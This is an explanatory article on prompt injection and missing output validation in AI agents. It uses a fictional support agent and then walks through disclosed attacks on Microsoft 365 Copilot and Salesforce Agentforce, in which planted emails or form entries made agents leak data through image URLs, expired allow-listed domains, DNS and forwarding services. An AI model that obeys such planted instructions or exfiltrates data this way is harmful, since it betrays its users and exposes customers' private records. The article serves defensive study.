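# Prompt injection and missing output validation in AI agents connected to external APIs

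## How an agent uses instructions, data and outside services

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows it as if the developer or the user had written it. If the software can also read private records and contact outside services, the model's next output may carry those records to the attacker. A developer can still stop the leak through output validation, in which software checks the output before anything displays, executes or sends it. Security catalogues list missing output validation as a separate weakness.

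The risk matters most for AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model requests. The word had no settled meaning for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) adopts a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is any function the software offers the model, such as a database query or a message to another company's service.

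### One request, step by step

A fictional firm that sells accounting software has built an agent for its support staff. One of the agent's two tools reads the firm's own sales records. The other queries a company-lookup service through an external API, an interface for exchanging data with a system that somebody else runs. This design is fairly ordinary. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* describes a Microsoft example in which a finance agent connects to vendor, email and invoice-enrichment tools.

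Larkfield Bakery wants to move to the small-business plan, which is open to firms with up to 50 staff. A support employee asks the agent whether the bakery qualifies.

The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads at one step. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, here to help support staff with questions about accounts. The employee's question follows. The context also includes a description of each tool, with its name, purpose and the values it needs. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's system places these descriptions in the system message. The guide recommends using the system prompt to explain when the model should and should not call each function. At this point, all the text in the context comes from the developer or the employee.

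The model then emits a tool call, a structured request for the sales record. It does nothing beyond emitting the request. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it; the developer's code runs the operation and passes back the result. In this case the result is Larkfield's record, with the company's name and country, its current plan, the price it pays, a contact's name and phone number, and a free-text field for notes. The record has no staff count, so the model emits a second call:

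```
{
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "look_up_company",
  "input": { "company": "Larkfield Bakery", "country": "GB" }
}
```

The layout follows a sample in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* that requests the weather in San Francisco. The "id" lets the software match the result to the call. The "name" identifies the tool, and "input" holds the arguments, the values the tool will use. The data's destination, the address of the lookup service, does not appear in the call because the developer wrote it into the tool's code, where the model cannot change it.

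Many other tools let the model choose the destination as well as the content. OpenAI's guide includes a function for sending email that takes the recipient and the body as arguments, and a tool that fetches any web page works the same way. This increases the risk of leaks, because someone who steers the model during a company lookup can change what is sent but not where it goes, while with the email tool they can change both. OpenAI also advises developers to pass arguments the program already knows in code instead of having the model fill them in. It recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also leaves fewer values under the model's control.

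The software runs the lookup, and the service returns a staff count of 12 and a paragraph describing the bakery, which both go into the context. In Anthropic's format, the result goes in a tool-result block inside a message with the role "user", and the block can hold plain text, documents or images. The software then sends the original messages to the model again, together with the model's own calls and the results. This time the model outputs the answer that Larkfield has 12 staff and qualifies. The loop ends because the model made no further call. A harder question could take many more rounds.

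By the end, the context holds text from at least four people. The developer wrote the system prompt, the employee wrote the question, a third person filled in the sales record, and a fourth, whom nobody at the firm has met, wrote the description of the bakery.

Where a tool runs affects where a developer can place a check. The lookup tool runs in the firm's own code, so that code can inspect every call before acting on it. Anthropic also offers tools that run on its own servers, such as web search and web fetching. Calls to these tools have usually finished by the time the developer's application sees them, so the provider would have to run any check that must happen before the request is sent.

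### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, abandoned a translation task because the text for translation contained an instruction of its own. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit and proposed calling it prompt injection. (A Twitter user had used the same phrase that May, and a company called Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI in the same month under the name "command injection".)

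Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in software that uses databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so the visitor can type part of a command. Programmers reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately so that it is treated only as a value. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current models because they have no reliable way to keep the two apart.

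Microsoft (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection the attacker is the person using the model, while in indirect injection someone else plants instructions in content that the model will read while serving an innocent user. For the support agent, a direct injection would come from an employee typing into the question box. An indirect one could arrive through the notes field of a sales record, if that field holds whatever a stranger entered in the firm's contact form, or through the lookup service, if companies write their own descriptions there. The employee would have no part in the indirect attack and might never see the injected text.

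Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had until then assumed that the user was the one prompting the model. Once an application retrieves documents and adds them to the model's input, an attacker can plant instructions in those documents and reach other people's sessions without any access to the application. They described attackers leaving the instructions on a public page for a search to retrieve, emailing them to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail, or tricking a user into pasting them. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built around GPT-4. They also noted that if the model can call an API, the planted instructions can make it use that API to communicate back to the attacker.

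Even a plain text file can contain the planted text. Microsoft expects injections in images, audio and video too as models come to accept them. The company counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security consequence, such as leaked data or an action the user never intended. Documents are put into the context to influence the output, and much of that influence harms nobody.

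People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which Willison (2024) complains about in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines jailbreaking, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, as attempts to subvert the safety filters built into a model. He uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on an application that join untrusted text to a prompt the developer wrote and trusts. An employee who coaxes the support agent into writing something obscene has jailbroken the model. A note in a sales record that makes the agent put a customer's phone number into a lookup is an injection. The model need not break any safety rule to comply, since sending details to the lookup service is part of its normal work. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is therefore not enough to prevent prompt injection.

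Some sources use these terms differently. *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, an article by Vanessa Ho on Microsoft's news site, uses "jailbreak" for any direct prompt attack. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 definition tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaking, and that by 2025 OWASP distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect techniques. A claim about "prompt injection" in an older document may therefore concern users misbehaving with a chatbot and have little to do with leaks.

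### How data leaves

Data exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. This requires an outbound route, and an agent usually has more of these than its developer anticipated.

| Outbound route | How the data travels | Must the user act? |
|---|---|---|
| API call or other tool call | The software runs the call and the arguments reach the service | No, unless the software asks for approval |
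| Email or posted message | The text reaches whoever can read it | No, unless the software asks for approval |
| Link in the answer | The browser requests the address when the user clicks | Yes |
| Image in the answer | The browser requests the address in order to draw the picture | No |
| Link preview in a chat window | The chat system requests the address to show a title and picture | No |
| Covert channel | An outsider observes whether the agent made a call at all | No |

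Data leaks through an agent's tools are often easy to see. Microsoft gives the example of an application that can write to public GitHub repositories, where anyone can read what it posts. Covert channels are much harder to see. If an outsider can tell whether the agent called a certain tool, the agent's choice to call it or not conveys one bit of information (yes or no), even when the arguments are harmless.

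Links and images can also send data out, which is less obvious because a web address looks like a place to fetch something from. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser requesting a page sends the site the full address, and that sites commonly log these addresses. If the address contains a customer's phone number, the site receives the number, whatever it sends back. Someone has to click a link for this to happen, but the browser loads images automatically when it displays the answer. The visible text may contain nothing sensitive, and the employee reading it sees at most a small picture.

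Chat systems such as Slack and Discord can also leak data, because they fetch any link posted in a conversation to show its title and a preview image. If the support agent posts its answers in such a channel, the chat system requests any link in them without a browser or a click. Willison (2024) had not thought of this route until he read a warning by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who noted that applications posting to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. An agent's developer could easily miss this risk, because the software that leaks the data belongs to another company and is working as designed.

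### What output validation is

In output validation, software outside the model checks the model's output before anything displays, executes or sends it. These checks fit naturally at two points in the support agent. Between the tool call and the lookup, the software could confirm that the "company" argument matches the name in the sales record and contains nothing more. Before the answer reaches the screen, the software could remove any image or link whose address is not on a destination allow-list, a fixed list of the addresses to which the agent may send data. Other designs ask the user. OpenAI says that when its software detects that a request would pass something from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

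Tool-calling systems can do some checking with little extra work from developers, who can overestimate what it covers. OpenAI recommends a strict mode, which ensures that each call has the fields and value types declared in the tool's format. The call for Larkfield Bakery would pass, but so would one with the contact's phone number in the "company" field, because a phone number written as text is still text. A tighter format helps when a field has few possible values, such as a list of country codes, but does little for a field that accepts free text.

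Input filtering checks text before it reaches the model and tries to catch planted instructions, whereas output validation checks what the model produces, whatever caused it. A product can have one without the other. The weakness catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit, includes a real case, which CVE Find reproduces, of a graphical interface for ChatGPT that validated its input but not the model's output. This allowed cross-site scripting, meaning a browser could run code supplied by an attacker.

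Output validation also does not establish whether an answer is true. If the lookup service reports 12 staff and the bakery has 120, the support agent will give a wrong answer that passes every check described so far. Conversely, a tool call that contains the price Larkfield pays may be accurate, but the lookup service still should not receive it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* makes a similar distinction, using "overreliance" for too much trust in a model's accuracy and "improper output handling" for insufficient validation of its output before other components receive it.

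Missing output validation is usually called improper output handling. OWASP reasons that anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a program that passes the output along unchecked gives that person indirect access to whatever the program can do. It advises treating the model like any other user and validating what it sends to other systems. Most of the harms that OWASP lists are familiar from ordinary web security, such as scripts that run in a browser or commands that delete a database. In one of its scenarios, though, a tool for summarising web pages reads a page with planted instructions and, with no output validation to stop it, sends sensitive content to an attacker's server. According to SC Media, improper output handling is still among the ten risks in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, and prompt injection is first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains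 Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP published that edition on 4 August.

MITRE lists this weakness as CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*. It applies to a product that uses a generative model without adequately checking that the outputs fit "the intended security, content, or privacy policy". This definition presupposes a policy, so someone at the firm has to decide which fields of a sales record may go to the lookup service before any software can check the support agent's lookups.

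## Why the combination leaks, and what an output check can guarantee

The support agent reads private customer records, takes in text that strangers wrote and sends requests to another company. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three abilities. A model follows instructions it finds in its context, and it cannot reliably rank them by who wrote them. Anyone who controls some of the untrusted content can therefore ask the agent to send them the private data through any outbound route it has.

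Tools that are safe alone, such as a database reader and a web fetcher, can leak data when the same agent has both. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had shown such leaks since April 2023. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound route. He worries most about people who assemble their own agents from different suppliers' tools, because no vendor controls the whole combination.

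One tool can supply several ingredients, so they are easy to miscount. The support agent has only two tools, but together they supply all three ingredients. The sales record is private data with an untrusted notes field, and the lookup service receives data and returns a stranger's text.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Suppose the firm takes away the private data by cutting off the agent's access to sales records, and the employee types in the company's name instead. Text planted in the bakery's description could no longer make the agent leak a customer record, though it could still make the agent send out whatever the employee typed. It could also make the agent report the wrong staff count, and Larkfield would then get a plan it does not qualify for.

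Removing the untrusted content is harder. The firm would have to drop the notes field and accept only a number from the lookup service, so that a stranger could not insert text. The number could still be false. Data could also leak without an attacker. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy. For example, an agent could disclose a customer's phone number by mistakenly including it in a lookup.

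The firm could remove outward communication by keeping its own copy of the staff counts and stripping every link and image from the agent's answers. Planted text could then no longer send anything out, but it could still distort the answers. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that Willison covered in June 2026, limits outbound requests, but OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect a response's accuracy.

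If the agent can change records, it can do harm even when no data leaves the firm. A planted note could make an agent with a tool for editing customer accounts move Larkfield to another plan or overwrite its price. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta*, a security vendor's article, objects that the three-ingredient argument covers only confidentiality and leaves out altered data and unauthorised actions. The objection is fair, and Meta's later "Rule of Two" counts changing data alongside outward communication. Editing can also give data a way out again if customers can see the fields the agent edits.

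The agent's job usually determines which ingredient has to stay. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an agent that reviews code from strangers. That agent has to read untrusted content, so the developer must remove something else. The support agent has to keep its access to customer records. Willison thinks the outbound route is generally the easiest ingredient to remove. The slides add that this route needs the closest guarding because a disclosure can't be undone, whereas a backup can restore an overwritten file.

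### The system prompt cannot enforce a boundary

A system prompt cannot guarantee that an agent with all three ingredients won't leak data, even though it influences every call the agent makes. If the developer added an instruction never to send contact details to the lookup service, the model would probably comply most of the time. But the model reads that instruction in the same context as the notes field, where a planted instruction may contradict it. If the model follows the planted instruction, the software that runs the resulting call has no rule of its own for blocking it.

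OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* therefore advises developers not to use the system prompt as a security control or treat it as a secret. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and an attacker who learns the limit may try to get round it. OWASP considers the disclosure less important than the application's design, which leaves an authorisation check to the model. If the bank's payment software enforced the limit, leaking the prompt would matter little.

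The system prompt can also add to the private data. A developer might paste in the firm's API key for the lookup service so that the model can include it in each call. The key is then in the context and can leak through any outbound route, even if the agent never reads a customer record. OWASP recommends keeping credentials in systems that the model does not directly access, which for the support agent means the lookup tool's own code. It also warns that hiding the prompt's wording achieves little, because attackers can work out many of the restrictions by watching how the application responds. According to SC Media, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list has an entry for "hidden context exposure" but none specifically for the system prompt.

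### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the programmer writes the command in advance, with a gap for the visitor's text:

```
SELECT plan FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The database takes the structure of the command from the programmer's text alone, so it can only compare the visitor's text with the names in the table. This works for every possible input, and nobody has to recognise an attack.

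David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent to a database engine's separate handling of instructions and data. A model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, so a label marking a passage as data is itself more text. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, or try to detect planted ones. David C regards these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make, and thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

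The argument shows that current models lack a built-in boundary, but finding out how often a well-trained model will be fooled requires tests. David C accepts that such techniques can make attacks harder. He concludes that developers should rely on deterministic safeguards (ordinary code that gives the same verdict every time) and assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the agent has.

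Code of this kind can restore some of the lost separation on the output side. A tool call has named fields, so software can treat the destination and the content differently even though the model did not. OWASP recommends parameterised queries wherever a model's output goes into a database command. These protect the database from the model, but they don't stop injected text from influencing the model.

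### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its own authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that let them name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular write.

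The support agent is in much the same position. It reads sales records with the firm's authority and queries the lookup service through the firm's account. A stranger who fills in the contact form can do neither, but gets the benefit of both if the agent obeys what the form says. Unlike Tymshare's customer, the stranger does not have to run the program.

Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but decided against it. The directory held other sensitive files besides the billing file, a list of forbidden names would need changing whenever somebody added another, and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Tymshare's rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for their own file, but could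 not give it one for the billing file.

David C thinks developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only limit the damage from the confusion. He endorses a principle from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this strict rule, the support agent would have only the rights of somebody filling in a contact form once it had read the notes field.

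### Five kinds of output check

A less drastic approach is to inspect each output and let the acceptable ones through. Output checks differ in what they inspect, and a single bad call is enough to show the differences. Joan Pell is the contact in Larkfield's sales record, and the lookup service has no business knowing her name. Because of a planted note, or by plain mistake, the model proposes this call:

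```
{
  "id": "call_03",
  "name": "look_up_company",
  "input": { "company": "Larkfield Bakery Joan Pell", "country": "GB" }
}
```

| Check | What the software inspects | Result for this call | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or schema | The fields and their value types | Pass: both values are text | Private data in a valid field |
| Safe encoding | Characters the receiving program might treat as code | Pass: the name contains none | Private data in harmless characters |
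| Destination | The address that will receive the data | Pass: the firm has approved the lookup service | Data that an approved address should not receive |
| Content | Whether the text looks private | Probably pass: many firms have a person's name | Private data that looks ordinary |
| Provenance | Where each value came from | Refuse: the name came from the contact field | Data with the wrong label, and facts that the call reveals merely by happening |

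The call is well formed and passes most of the checks. Those checks are still worth having because each prevents some other failure. Safe encoding ensures that the receiving program treats the model's text as text. Without it, a script in the agent's answer could run in the employee's browser, or stray characters in a company name could alter the rest of a request.

A destination check does little for the lookup tool, because the developer has already fixed its address. It is much more useful for a tool that sends email, where it can refuse any recipient outside the firm, but it cannot judge what an approved recipient should get. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma. Fetching a public web address is normally acceptable unless the address contains confidential data, so a fixed list that always allows the site is insecure and one that always blocks it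 is too restrictive. Willison has also recorded two products with faulty lists. One list included a service on which attackers could hold their own accounts, and the other still included an expired domain that anyone could buy.

Content checks depend on guesswork. Software can search for text formatted like a phone number, but people's names have no fixed format, and a filter that blocked every name would also block lookups of firms named after their founders. Another model could judge the text instead, but it would sometimes be wrong. A filter may still be the best available check on the body of an email, because no fixed rule describes every acceptable message.

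For the lookup, the firm can do better by comparing the "company" argument with the name in the sales record, which is a simple provenance check. This catches Joan Pell's name without having to recognise it as a name. It works because a lookup has one right value, which the software already holds. Most outputs have no single right value, so they need a general rule about where data from each source may go.

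### The information-flow rule

Such a rule exists, and it is much older than language models. A call may send data only if the destination has clearance for the labels on that data, and only if untrusted text has not chosen the destination. In symbols:

```
allow the call only if   R ⊆ S   and   c = T
```

R is the set of everyone who can read what arrives at the destination, and S is the set of everyone permitted to read the data. R ⊆ S means that everyone who can read what arrives is permitted to read the data. The label c is T (trusted) if only trusted sources influenced the agent's choice of destination, and U (untrusted) otherwise.

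*SPA* (2026) traces the two conditions to the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps sensitive data from unauthorised destinations, and the Biba model, which keeps untrustworthy information from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft state versions of both for AI agents.

Labels also need a rule for combination. If an output draws on two pieces of data, only people permitted to read both may read the output, so the software takes the intersection of the two sets. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted. For the proposed call this gives:

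```
S(company name)  = {support staff, lookup service}
S(contact name)  = {support staff}
S(both together) = {support staff}
R                = {lookup service}
```

The lookup service is not in the combined set, so the software refuses the call. It would allow the call if the only data sent were the company name, because the developer, a trusted source, chose the address, and the lookup service may read the name. If the agent had an email tool and took the recipient from the notes field, c would be U, so the software would refuse the message whatever it contained.

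Either condition is useful alone. Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality condition does not stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits the effect because data reaches only people with permission to read it. The trust condition allows private data to leave when only trusted text led to the decision, on the assumption that someone intended it to be sent. Under this condition, an employee could ask the agent to email Larkfield's price to the bakery's accountant. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, require only one of the two conditions for tools that send data out. That permits the accountant's email, as well as a lookup triggered by planted text if it contains nothing secret. The strict rule, which requires both conditions, would refuse the email unless the firm had cleared the accountant in advance.

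The rule is hard to apply to a language model because software cannot tell which parts of the context influenced an output. The safe assumption is that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also observes that a model's context may combine tokens from several sources, and suggests labelling by message boundaries and roles. Under the safe assumption, once the model has read Larkfield's whole record, everything it writes carries the restriction on the contact's name, so even a lookup of "Larkfield Bakery" would fail. If the notes field is in the context, any destination the model chooses afterwards is also untrusted.

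Costa and colleagues avoid much of this by hiding restricted data from the main model. The software stores each restricted field and shows the model a placeholder. The model writes a call using the placeholder for the company name, and the software fills in the name along with its label. The approach builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which a model with no tools handles the untrusted text. That model could read the bakery's description and return only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the firm has 50 staff or fewer. Planted text can then influence the main model through at most one bit, though that bit may be wrong. Later experiments have measured how many tasks agents can no longer complete under designs like this.

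The same rule can apply to the text an employee sees. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) treats the reply as another destination with its own label, so a public chat window has lower clearance than an internal one. A developer who checks only tool calls would miss leaks through the reply.

The guarantee has limits even when the software works perfectly. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which covers data the agent sends directly but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent looks up only customers who want to change plan, each call reveals something about a customer to the lookup service. A stronger guarantee would essentially forbid outside calls after the agent had read anything private, so the support agent could no longer do its job. The proof also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.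 Kolluri and colleagues add that the protection holds only when someone has labelled the data appropriately and specified the policies correctly. If the firm marks the contact's name as public, for example, the software will let it through.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Many defences offer a lower attack success rate instead of a guarantee. A low rate can still be a poor defence, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

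```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With p at 1% and n at 500, this is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt, or at the 14th if the filter stops 95% of attacks. This is why Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, calls even 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

The attempts are rarely independent, though, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than 99.3%. Suppose the 1% is an average over many different planted texts, of which one in a hundred always works on a given model and the rest never do. Sending one text 500 times then gives a 1% chance of success, while sending 500 different texts gives a chance close to 99.3%. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and recommends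 watching for failed tool calls so that defenders can respond before an attack succeeds.

Dependence between attempts also affects what a test can show. Willison reports a July 2026 evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models running in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4% would still produce no successes one time in twenty. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 observations, and the corresponding rate is about 4%. The result is strong evidence of improvement, and Willison takes it seriously while asking for more independent confirmation. By itself, it cannot rule out a success rate that would matter against an attacker who can make 500 different attempts.

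Repeating an attack doesn't help against a deterministic check that correctly refuses every recipient outside the firm, because the check gives the same result every time. But if the list contains a mistake, an attacker who finds it once can exploit it every time until somebody corrects the list.

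## Vulnerabilities disclosed in deployed products

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a mistake of this kind in its allow-list. In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, published EchoLeak, a way to get private data out of Copilot by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711).

### EchoLeak

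Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chat history, among other places (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but outsiders can email them, so Copilot can retrieve an outsider's text along with internal documents.

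The planted email does nothing until the employee asks Copilot a work question and the search retrieves the email as relevant. The model then has the email and the company's own documents in one context. It follows the email's instructions and writes an answer containing an image with private data in its address. When the browser requests the image, it sends the data out in the address. Anything in the context could leak this way, including the earlier conversation. "Zero-click" means only that the employee need not click a link; the attack still requires them to use Copilot, as they ordinarily would.

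The attack got past four safeguards. A classifier screened for injected instructions before the model read them, but it missed this email. Ravia says that realistic examples for training such classifiers are scarce. Other software removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved service would fetch material from other addresses on request. Copilot also normally cites the documents it has used, which might have alerted the employee, but the planted text could suppress the citation.

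The link remover and the browser's image list are both output checks. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step of the attack to the safeguard it defeated. Once the link remover had failed, an attacker could get data out if the employee clicked a link. The image list also had to fail before the attack worked without a click. The link remover would have stopped both versions if it had recognised every form of link, because it was also meant to remove external images.

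Reddy and Gujral conclude that EchoLeak demonstrated a complete failure of Copilot's isolation mechanisms. This is slightly overstated, because the browser's list of approved services did block requests sent directly to the researchers' server. The researchers had to search the approved services for one that would forward a request.

Ravia calls the underlying error an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, but Ravia wants a new name to help people develop specific defences. He thinks that naming the stack overflow, one kind of buffer overflow, was extremely important in developing a specific defence against it.

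The information-flow rule would already have blocked EchoLeak, because a stranger's email influenced where the data would be sent. But applied strictly, the rule would also stop Copilot from including any link in an answer after reading outside mail, a significant restriction for an assistant whose work includes reading mail.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* quotes Microsoft's advisory, which describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and customers did not need to do anything. Aim knew of no customers who had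 been harmed. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not obtained sensitive user data. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in a better position to know than Aim, but outsiders cannot easily check its claim.

Aim also claimed that this was the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, which is open to dispute. Zenity, another security company, points to a June 2023 demonstration in which Johann Rehberger got data out of a Bing agent through images. It also cites a talk at the 2024 Black Hat conference in which its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, showed what it calls a "0click compromise" of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia answers that earlier attacks required the user to point a chatbot at a malicious resource, or strongly restricted what could leak. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*,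 regards the attack as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. The image method had been public for nearly two years when Microsoft finished its patch.

### Two leaks from one kind of web form

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents that work with customer records. Many Salesforce customers also use Web-to-Lead, a feature that stores whatever a visitor enters in a public web form as a lead, the record of a possible customer. The notes field in the fictional support agent's sales records works the same way.

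In September 2025 Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce Agentforce in which a stranger submits a sales lead form containing planted instructions. The instructions take effect only when an employee asks the agent about that lead. The agent then reads other customer data and displays an image whose address includes that data. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists contact details, the sales pipeline, internal communications and historical records as the data at risk. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, describes the attack as a classic case of the lethal trifecta.

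Salesforce had a list of trusted addresses for images. One domain on it had expired, and Noma's researchers found that anybody could buy it for $5. The browser applied the list correctly, so finding the problem required checking who owned the domains rather than testing the browser.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On 8 September, 42 days after the report, Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs for Agentforce, which restricts the agent's output to an allow-list of destinations, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*) that its patches prevented agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. The same article advises customers to search their existing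 leads for submissions containing unusual instructions. Blocking the outbound route does not remove planted text, which could become dangerous again if another route opened.

On 24 September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, another route that began with the same kind of form and reached the same kind of records. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the data left through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. A DNS lookup can reach an outside server before any page or image loads. Trusted URLs was supposed to remove untrusted links from the agent's output, but Zenity bypassed it. Zenity had reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the link removal on 18 August.

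The two flaws call for different maintenance. Before ForcedLeak, the list of allowed domains included an expired one, and removing it would have blocked that route. A perfect list would not have prevented SalesBleed, because the software that applied it did not catch every output that could cause a request. In either year, Salesforce could truthfully have told customers that it restricted where output could go, but they would have learned more by asking which kinds of output the restriction covered and when someone had last reviewed the list.

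A narrower database tool would have limited the loss in both cases. Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes, but Zenity says the planted text could have been written to extract anything the agent's query tool could reach. In a typical deployment, that includes accounts and contacts. An agent answering a question about one lead may not need permission to query all the others.

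三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that planted text could also make Agentforce post phishing messages to Slack. Employees may trust such a message because it comes from their company's own agent, and it can do harm without containing any private data. A rule about where customer records may go would therefore not stop it. The software would need a separate rule about what the agent may post, or a person to approve the message.

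Besides SalesBleed, there was another later finding in Agentforce. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that in April Capsule Security reported leaks through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and that both vendors issued patches. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, stresses how long the planted text can remain dormant. In SalesBleed, it sat in the record until an employee asked the agent to process it. The person who triggers the leak may have no connection with whoever filled in the form.

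### Approved services that pass requests on

Aim Security's team, which found EchoLeak, kept testing Copilot after Cato Networks bought the company in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reported three more zero-click leaks. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, but they differed in how the data got out. Microsoft has fixed all three.

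*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes another attack that used images. Copilot put confidential information in an image address, and when the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it from the attacker's server. The browser therefore contacted a Microsoft service, much as it had in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of permitted image addresses that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft appears to have addressed the service that EchoLeak used but left another that could be used in a similar way, although it is unclear from the public accounts how the two repairs relate.

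An allow-list of addresses is less effective for services like these. Under the information-flow rule, whoever controls the address a service forwards to counts as a reader of anything sent to that service. Listing Bing identifies the company running the service but gives little indication of who will receive the data. A developer adding a service to the list therefore needs to know whether it fetches, redirects or publishes what it receives.

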